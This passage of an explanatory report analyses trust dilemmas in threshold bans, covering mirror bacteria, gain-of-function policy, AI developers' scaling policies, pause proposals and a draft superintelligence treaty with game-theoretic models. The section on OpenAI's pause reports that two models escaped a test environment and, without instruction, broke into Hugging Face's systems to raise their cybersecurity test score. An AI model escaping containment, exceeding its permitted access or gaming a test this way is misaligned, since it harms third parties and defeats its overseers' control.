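| Its own bacteria would help it prepare a defence | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 82% |
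| It also doubts that the danger is so great | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 67% |

With the first set of values, the government holds back even if it is certain that its rival is cheating. It still has much to fear, because the rival's cheating cuts its payoff from 10 to 1, but it cannot reduce that harm by crossing the limit too.

### Why a state or group might cross anyway

A government might want live mirror bacteria to test drugs and vaccines against them. In the table, this creates a trust dilemma, but one that tolerates a lot of suspicion, because the government crosses the limit only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival has. The benefit is also limited, since a vaccine for people would not save crops or forests, and some of the early work could probably use mirror molecules instead of living cells. But rivals would have trouble telling such a project from a weapons programme, as they would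 have had with the CIA's copy of a Soviet germ bomblet.

Governments may also disagree about the danger. The online post *Biological risk from the mirror world* calls the threat avoidable, but "only if we have common knowledge of it", meaning that everyone knows of the danger and knows that the others know. A government that accepts the warning may doubt that its rival does. The rival might think the bacteria are mostly harmless, or trust its own laboratories to contain them. If it values crossing alone at more than 10, it will cross whatever others do. The statement by the American and Chinese organisations is modest evidence that experts in both countries agree about the danger, but it does not show what either government believes.

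The risk that mirror bacteria would harm their user does not deter people who do not mind that harm. The Think Global Health article says it is hard to imagine anyone wanting mirror bacteria as a weapon, except an extremist group that wants to cause as much damage as possible. It also notes that some states, including South Africa, have developed biological weapons in secret. A state might care less about harm to itself in an all-out nuclear war, which is when Soviet planners meant to use plagues. The estimated cost would prevent most extremist groups from creating mirror bacteria for now, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and easier to create.

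A few extremists could not start the chain of fear in Baliga and Sjöström's model, because other governments could not protect themselves from the extremists' mirror bacteria by making their own. They would try to stop the extremists instead. They would also try to stop a reckless state, and because a release could harm every country, even governments with no quarrel with that state would have a reason to act. Governments that suspect a secret mirror programme may therefore be more likely to respond with sanctions, sabotage or attack than with a programme of their own. KZ24 reports that RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a strategy in July 2026 to prevent anyone from creating mirror life.

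### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function researchers alter a germ so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. They hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines in advance. Unlike mirror bacteria, this work already exists and has many defenders. The American Society for Microbiology says that stopping broad categories of the research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Other experts made similar objections in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

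Opponents of gain-of-function research think it could start the pandemic it is supposed to prevent. The campaign site GMWatch quotes a critic who suspected that scientists were using the distant danger of mirror life to avoid the question of how to regulate gain-of-function work.

The American government used to fund such research, subject to review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments. Reason (2025) reports that Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent critic of the research, called the order a "major step". It also reports that others were disappointed that the order did not ban the funding outright. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health suspended funding for 40 experiments.

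The ban on funding came a year later, in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The White House issued it on 20 July 2026. Its main terms are:

- Federal agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research". This covers work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a germ spread more easily or resist vaccines. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms.
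- If a project might produce such a result, an independent body must first review it to make sure that it does not meet the definition. Agencies can request a faster review in a declared health or farming emergency, or if the work is critical to national security.
- Agencies may not fund life sciences research in "countries of concern", or by institutions and individuals of concern elsewhere abroad.
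- Purely computational research remains legal unless it involves one of these foreign countries, institutions or individuals.

The policy does not mention mirror ribosomes or other intermediate steps, so reviewers may have to decide case by case which of them come too close to a living cell.

The policy relies mainly on researchers to report themselves. They must state in writing whether a project might be dangerous, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the denials each year. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. This penalty is a much stronger threat to a university than to a company that has never taken federal money. The policy states that stopping all such research would require further legislation, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) repeated in November.

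Agencies had until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions. Their own detailed rules are due by mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued those rules and set up the review body.

The United States is encouraging other governments to stop dangerous gain-of-function research but, as with germ weapons in 1969, it did not wait for them. A government that shared the microbiologists' view of the benefits might find it harder to keep up such restraint. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 10, doing the research alone at 9, both sides doing it at 6, and being the only one without it at 3. It would then resume the research if it thought there was more than a 25% chance that a rival was continuing in secret. A rival would also have some reason to be suspicious, because American laboratories can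 still get federal money for work close to what the policy prohibits once it has passed review, and the policy does not ban privately funded work.

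## AI developers' pledges to stop at dangerous capabilities

Several AI companies have promised not to go past certain capabilities until they can do so safely. Each promise is a self-imposed threshold ban. The company chooses the threshold, tests its own models and can rewrite the promise later. Its rivals have made different promises or none, so if it stops, one of them may carry on and take the lead. Three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have each written into their policies how a rival's conduct could change what they do.

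### How a company's safety policy works

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety policy for frontier (most advanced) AI models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the parts they share, including capability thresholds at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards.

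OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, sets a High and a Critical capability level for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known germs, or if it can run the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

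OpenAI decides what to do about a model in four steps:

1. It runs automated tests before release. It has decided in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a level.
2. If the results are unclear, experts can study the model more closely, sometimes with laboratory trials.
3. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has reached the level and recommends safeguards.
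4. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability without adequate safeguards. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards when it published the framework, so it promised to "halt further development" of any such model until it had. But OpenAI itself would write the safeguards that ended the halt. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, so the promise could change before it applied.

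Anthropic's original pledge was stricter. The company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, whatever its rivals did. For the first big step up, in May 2025, it introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse. It considered their cost reasonable, so at that level it did not have to choose between the pledge and keeping up with its rivals.

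### What each company does if a rival goes ahead

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

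The last condition prevents two companies that both follow this rule from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. If one has weak safeguards, the other may lower its own to just above that level, but the first then has no excuse to go lower. A careless company that follows no such rule could still lead the others to lower their safeguards towards its own level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

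OpenAI's standard of proof is higher than the one in the 1936 battleship treaty, whose signatories invoked their escalator clause without convincing evidence. But OpenAI's standard may be hard to meet, because the framework covers rival systems still in development as well as released ones, and outsiders can usually see and test only those that have been released. OpenAI mentioned only releases when it announced the framework. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's clause could free the company from its promise to halt, because the framework lists the halt alongside the safeguards.

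Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the company consider rivals' models whenever it assesses the risk of its own, rather than under a separate clause. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its model would add little risk if another public model is just as capable and has few safeguards. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches the security other companies give similar models. Security here mostly means protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards.

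Google DeepMind sets no standard of proof for these comparisons and does not promise to announce when they have changed a decision. An internal "governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack review, criticises this reliance on internal judgement and calls the framework's governance section thin. Google DeepMind recommends exceptionally strong security for models that could fully automate AI research, but says the whole industry would have to adopt it.

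The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the old pledge with two narrower promises. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
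- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

If a careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies. Anthropic can then go ahead without proving that the competitor has crossed any threshold.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Anthropic (February 2026) |
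|---|---|---|---|
| **What a rival has to do** | Build or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Have a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards or no better security | Be close to a highly capable model without strong safety measures |
| **How sure the company must be** | It must rigorously confirm the rival's act | No stated standard | It needs no proof, because it promises to delay only if it has evidence that rivals are far behind or safe |
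| **What the company may then do** | Lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Count its own release as less risky, or accept security that matches other companies' | Continue without a promise to delay |
| **Who judges** | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and OpenAI's leaders decide | An internal governance function | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |

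Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve any decision that depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create the risk anyway. Anthropic must also explain its reasoning in the public report on its models' risks that it publishes every three to six months.

#### How often Anthropic's promises would apply

Anthropic's promise to delay when in the lead is less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. Suppose Anthropic must be 95% sure that no competitor is close to a highly capable model. If it has one competitor, with a 5% chance of being close, the promise just applies. If it has three, each with an independent 5% chance, Anthropic can be only about 86% sure, and the promise does not apply. A single competitor whose progress is hidden might be enough to rule out a delay.

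A pause would also shrink the lead that justified it. If Anthropic were six months ahead and thought two months was the smallest significant lead, it could pause for about four months while a competitor kept working. It would then be free to resume development even if it had not solved the safety problem.

#### Three different thresholds

Each company also defines the most worrying capability, AI that does AI research, in its own way, so a company could cross a rival's threshold without crossing its own. Anthropic's test is doubled progress. OpenAI's Critical level includes AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind asks whether AI could fully replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at about the same cost.

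Outsiders would struggle to see a company cross any of these thresholds, because the crossing happens inside the company and may involve no new product. OpenAI's test of several months of faster progress would confirm a crossing only after the fact. OpenAI also lists an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human, but a company could keep such an agent to itself.

### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

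Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that the thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that they are safe, but passing does not show that they are dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish.

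The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that clear evidence of danger would persuade other companies and governments to act, but governments had moved slowly and become more interested in growth and competitiveness. The third reason was that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, RAND says its security standard for protecting models from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" to meet, and that meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies.

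Anthropic also argued more broadly that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because it expected rivals to continue without strong safeguards, and did not claim that any had already done so at the dangerous levels. This reasoning undermines restraint in a trust dilemma.

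The argument about competition is correct that one company's pause doesn't stop the others, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it to justify continuing. If several do, all of them continue, each believing that it is making the world safer. The argument also omits the effect that a pledge may have on other companies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. But they did so when the policies required little sacrifice, so this is only weak evidence that they would also copy a pause that required a large one.

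The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic had replaced firm limits with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. He also credited the company for admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking its word later. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Some critics replied that if the pledge had always depended on other companies, Anthropic should have written it that way.

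In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it should (Anthropic, 2026). The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even when neither of its promises applies. This reassures rivals less than a promise to pause would, because they cannot tell when Anthropic will do so. But rivals may not have believed the old pledge, since a company that expects a pause to ruin it will probably find a way out of its commitment. A narrower promise that the company would keep could reassure them more.

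### OpenAI's pause after its models attacked another company

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment, as the company admitted that month, according to Fortune (2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger research model. Without being told to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

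OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards.

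This shows that a leading company will sometimes stop without a promise that its rivals will stop too. It doesn't show that the company would accept falling behind. Take the values from the worked example of a trust dilemma, which are in the first row below. A short pause costs a company less than a permanent ban, so suppose it gets 3 instead of 0 if its rival carries on. Suppose also that its own incident makes it 2 points worse off if it continues, because the same thing could happen again. The results for different pauses are:

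| | Both pause | Only this company continues | Both continue | Only this company pauses | The company continues if it puts the chance that its rival will continue above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long pause, no incident | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Short pause, no incident | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Short pause after its own incident | 10 | 6 | 2 | 3 | No limit: it pauses in any case |
| Long pause after its own incident | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |

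With these values, a company will pause briefly after an incident of its own even if it is certain that its rivals will continue. It will agree to a long pause only if it has some confidence that they will pause too. OpenAI's pause is the easiest kind to explain without assuming that companies trust each other.

Two weeks also gave rivals very little time to notice the pause and change their plans, so the episode is weak evidence of whether they would slow down too or try to gain an advantage. OpenAI does not seem to have lost its position because of the pause. Some weeks later, the technology writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, still described OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies that dominated the frontier.

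### The employees' letter

In July 2026 employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country faced strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz endorsed its request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

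The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that many of those he had spoken to didn't want a pause, just the option of one later with support from a third party. Some wanted more, including Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that companies had to coordinate to survive it.

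Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, but the letter's complaint about pressure would fit a trust dilemma just as well. Tools for checking whether rivals had slowed down might be enough in a trust dilemma, but a prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the letter on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly behaved AI agents could do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, whereas OpenAI's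 pause lasted about two weeks.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
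3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step of its CEO's plan, admitting evaluators, without waiting for other companies, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The same day, Altman said that he agreed about the need to slow down and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Neither company had yet promised to stop anything.

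#### What evaluators could add

Anthropic's policy promises a delay only if there is strong evidence about competitors. A permanent evaluator inside OpenAI could supply some of that evidence if it were allowed to tell Anthropic or the public what it found. Evaluators could also examine the training process as well as the finished model, since a model would acquire a dangerous capability during training.

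Employee-level access would create a commercial version of the transparency–security trade-off, because anyone who had it could learn training methods that rivals would pay a lot for. Anthropic already limits what its own staff can see. Until July 2026 it promised to share the full text of its risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance, but it now promises to share it with at least 200 employees. When its policy requires an outside review, it still lets reviewers see every section, but it may divide the sections among several of them.

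One of the four versions of *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for AI developers, has a single auditor test the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. The evaluators in the first step of Amodei's plan could report that a company had broken its promises, but they could not trigger a joint pause. That would have to come from the second step.

#### Disagreement about slowing down together

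Amodei wanted the government to exempt companies from antitrust law, which might forbid competitors from agreeing on how fast they work. Altman replied that companies could start building confidence in their safety without waiting for an exemption or new laws. Companies may not need an exemption to use evaluators and published standards. A joint limit on the rate of progress is a harder case, because customers could argue that the companies had agreed to hold back better products.

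Elon Musk, who leads the rival developer SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Outsiders could easily check such a limit, but it would apply only to products. A company could cross every dangerous threshold in private and release the result as soon as a rival did, so everyone would have reason to suspect a breakout.

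Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed independent evaluators but warned against letting a handful of companies control the technology. The investor David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some readers took the essay for marketing. Any company near the front would also gain from rules that stopped others from catching up. This is a reason to examine the terms of a slowdown carefully, but the danger could still be real.

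Amodei did not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he supported tighter restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. This limit on the plan resembles Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead, but it concerns countries rather than companies. Alberto reports that the Chinese government called the essay part of a "Cold War playbook", and that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that whoever wins AI wins. Agreements between governments would therefore have to overcome objections from both leading countries.

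#### From promises to a speed limit

By early December Amodei had published a second essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei's essay proposes principles for legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside companies. It also proposes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better successors. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

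A legal limit on the speed of AI progress would apply to careless companies as well as careful ones, unlike Anthropic's own policy. But a regulator would need a way to measure that speed. Anthropic changed its definition of dangerously fast progress in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold was difficult to put into practice. It decided, for example, that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it down by the same amount. Another company or a regulator could reasonably decide that it would be.

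## Proposed treaties to halt the development of superintelligence

A company or country that stops developing superintelligence alone can fall behind its rivals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty meant to stop every country at once. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and believe that developers are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. They estimate that if the United States had paused alone in 2025, the nearest Chinese company would have caught up in about six months. If China had paused too but nobody had enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably have caught up within a couple of years.

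Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. They wrote the draft for leaders who might later change their minds.

### Limits on training and research

The MIRI draft forbids superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft's practical limits apply to computation, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on a chip.

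| Size of the training run (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance, American and Chinese inspectors approve it on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

The ban would begin below the level of training computation that developers had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but not heavily retrain them. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and passing that point might be impossible to undo. The treaty would therefore forbid many models that are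 probably harmless, although a technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

A limit on computation would not stay effective for long if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less computation. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on better AI chips, and on ways of training outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but that they see no alternative.

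The list of approved methods would give inspectors a simple warning sign. If a monitored training run used an unfamiliar technique, somebody would probably have done forbidden research. The consultants of 1946 wanted a similar signal when they proposed to outlaw every uranium mine that the international authority did not control.

### How countries would check on each other

Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips, so most of the checking would start with them. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

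Private owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models under monitoring. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Tracking them looks relatively easy, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one of the machines needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues are much more confident about finding large data centres than small clusters, and they expect the limit of 16 chips to be hard to enforce.

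Checking the research ban would depend more on people. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. They concede that a small research group would be much harder to notice than a data centre.

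The draft treaty would protect military and commercial secrets by letting sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and less on visits by foreign inspectors. That would make the treaty easier to sign, but assurance of compliance would be weakest at military and intelligence sites, where a rival would be most likely to suspect a secret project.

Letting countries keep their AI chips also shortens warning time. If countries destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. A country that broke the treaty in the MIRI draft could seize its own monitored data centres and start training at once. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they want people to be able to keep using existing AI and expect monitoring to reveal a breakout in time. The draft also allows a cap on chip production, so that no country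 could build up a large reserve before leaving.

### Who would decide that a country had cheated

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. The United States and China would be its first members, and it could act only if both agreed. If a member suspected a hidden site, the Council could order a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. But an inspection in the United States or China would require that country's approval. Either country could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

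Scher and colleagues, like Baruch's critics in 1946, expect countries to act without a vote if necessary. Under their proposed treaty, the United States and China would each run their own intelligence effort, and any member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project could take "Protective Actions" without the Council's permission. Members would try sanctions and diplomacy first if there were time, but the last resorts would include sabotage and military strikes.

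The draft treaty does not say what makes evidence credible, and Article 25 of the 1936 battleship treaty similarly set no standard of proof. Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action, but a nuclear-armed government might well break that promise if a rival struck its data centres, especially if the government had not broken the treaty.

Members could not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. Those countries might still rent computing power under monitoring, and Protective Actions would apply to them too. The right to own and make chips would be one of the main rewards for joining, much as help with civilian nuclear technology was under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

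A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving would be hard to prevent, and cite North Korea, which left the non-proliferation treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed its nuclear test.

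The halt would have no fixed end and might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the problem of control and governments had dealt with dangers such as mass unemployment. Suspicion would probably rise and fall several times over that time. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project would succeed against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

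### Why a limit on computation drifts

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. If a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two. About five weeks after that, the training computation would fall below the MIRI limit of 10²⁴.

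The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Operations needed after two years | Years until the model fits under 10²⁴ | Years until it fits under 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Fivefold | 4.0 × 10²³ | 1.4 | 4.3 |

Once training the model takes less than 10²² operations, nobody has to report it. The threefold figure comes from a period when companies could do this research freely. A research ban would presumably slow the fall in the computation required, but how much would depend on how many researchers obeyed it.

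If the computation needed for a given AI capability fell threefold each year, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would also have to fall, to about five after one year and less than one after three, to give the same protection. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is their main argument for restricting research as well as computation.

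The computation needed sometimes falls in jumps, which give governments less time to lower the limits than a steady fall would. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the average rate. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

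A limit on training also does not restrict what people do with a finished model. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on verification in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) points out that some models gain new capabilities when they use more computation for reasoning, with no further training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. In September 2026, however, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If he is right, inspectors would have to monitor what models do as well as how developers train them. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more intrusive measures and might become impossible as models improved.

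### When cheating pays

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask how good the monitoring of an AI treaty would have to be. They study devices that manufacturers could build into AI chips to prove what a chip had done or to block forbidden uses. In their model, two blocs have agreed to restrain AI, and either can cheat in secret. If one catches the other cheating, it abandons the treaty too, and the two race to develop AI.

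Restraint is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The terms have the following meanings:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. Mutual restraint has a value of 1, so a U(W) of 1.5 means that a government values winning one and a half times as much as restraint.
- P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first to cheat wins the race, if there is no catastrophe.

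Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe. The left-hand side is therefore what a bloc can expect from cheating first, and the right-hand side is what it gets from restraint. Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to assume that U(W) is at most 1.5 and P(doom) at least 10%. With those two values, 1.5 × 0.9 is 1.35, and restraint holds if the first cheat's chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or 74%. Other values give very different limits:

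| Value of winning, U(W) | Chance of catastrophe, P(doom) | Restraint holds if the first cheat's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 40% | No limit: cheating never pays |

If one government cheats and its rival responds immediately, each has about an even chance of winning. In the fourth row, those odds do not deter cheating. Better monitoring cannot save a treaty if governments want to win badly enough and think a catastrophe is unlikely.

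The 10% figure comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie doubled this because the survey allowed for the possibility that countries would cooperate, and because a race might also cause a war. The limit of 1.5 on the value of winning is a judgement about what governments want and has much less evidence behind it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their results are very sensitive to this limit.

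When P(doom), the chance of catastrophe, is high enough, cheating is never worthwhile, however large a lead it brings. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U(W), but their own inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W). If U(W) is 3, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 67%, not the 33% their formula gives. For any U(W) above 2, the error makes a treaty look safer than it is.

They also concede that a government would probably rather lose to a rival than lose control to AI. This makes cheating a little more attractive, because a government that cheats has less to fear from losing to its rival. If defeat by a rival is worth 0.2 instead of 0, the limit in the first row falls from 74% to 70%.

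A country that is already ahead may refuse to join. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning a race. With the values in the first row, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than the 1 it gets from restraint. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions. In this example, the concessions would need to be worth just over 0.08 to the leader, or just over 0.44 if winning is worth 2.

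A device that only reports what a chip is doing leaves both sides free to race as soon as the treaty fails, and each would still have many chips. A device that blocks forbidden uses makes cheating harder, but if one side got around it while the other remained restricted, the cheater could gain a much larger lead.

### What suspicion adds

Aarne and Petrie's condition applies to a bloc that expects its rival to comply. A bloc that doubts its rival will comply may cheat even when the condition holds. The following calculation extends their analysis using their payoffs, but they do not make it themselves.

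Suppose U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10%, as in the first row. The first to cheat has a 65% chance of winning, and if both cheat at the same time each has a 50% chance. The four outcomes are then worth:

- 1 for mutual restraint
- 0.8775 for crossing alone (1.35 × 0.65)
- 0.675 if both cross (1.35 × 0.5)
- 0.4725 for being left behind (1.35 × 0.35)

This is a trust dilemma. If its rival is honest, the bloc gets 1 by holding back and 0.8775 by crossing, so it would never cheat for gain. Crossing loses it 0.1225 in that case, but holding back loses it 0.2025 if its rival cheats. It will therefore cross if it thinks the chance that its rival will cheat is above 0.1225/(0.1225 + 0.2025), or about 38%.

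| First cheat's chance of winning | The bloc crosses if it puts the chance of a cheating rival above |
|---|---|
| 55% | 79% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 65% | 38% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 75% | No limit: it crosses in any case |

When the first side to cheat has a 70% chance of winning, the treaty meets Aarne and Petrie's condition but still collapses if either side has a fairly modest suspicion of the other. Each percentage point that earlier detection takes off that chance raises the level of suspicion the treaty can tolerate by about four points. Good monitoring should also reduce suspicion itself.

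The figures assume that compliance has not weakened a bloc's ability to race once it discovers the cheating. If compliance has weakened that ability, the bloc would tolerate less suspicion than the table shows.

### Is winning worth having?

Writers who disagree about an AI treaty often argue about inspections, but they disagree more fundamentally about what the first country to build superintelligence would gain. If the danger to that country outweighs the gain, inspections only have to reassure governments that already want restraint. Otherwise, inspections have to deter governments that want to cheat.

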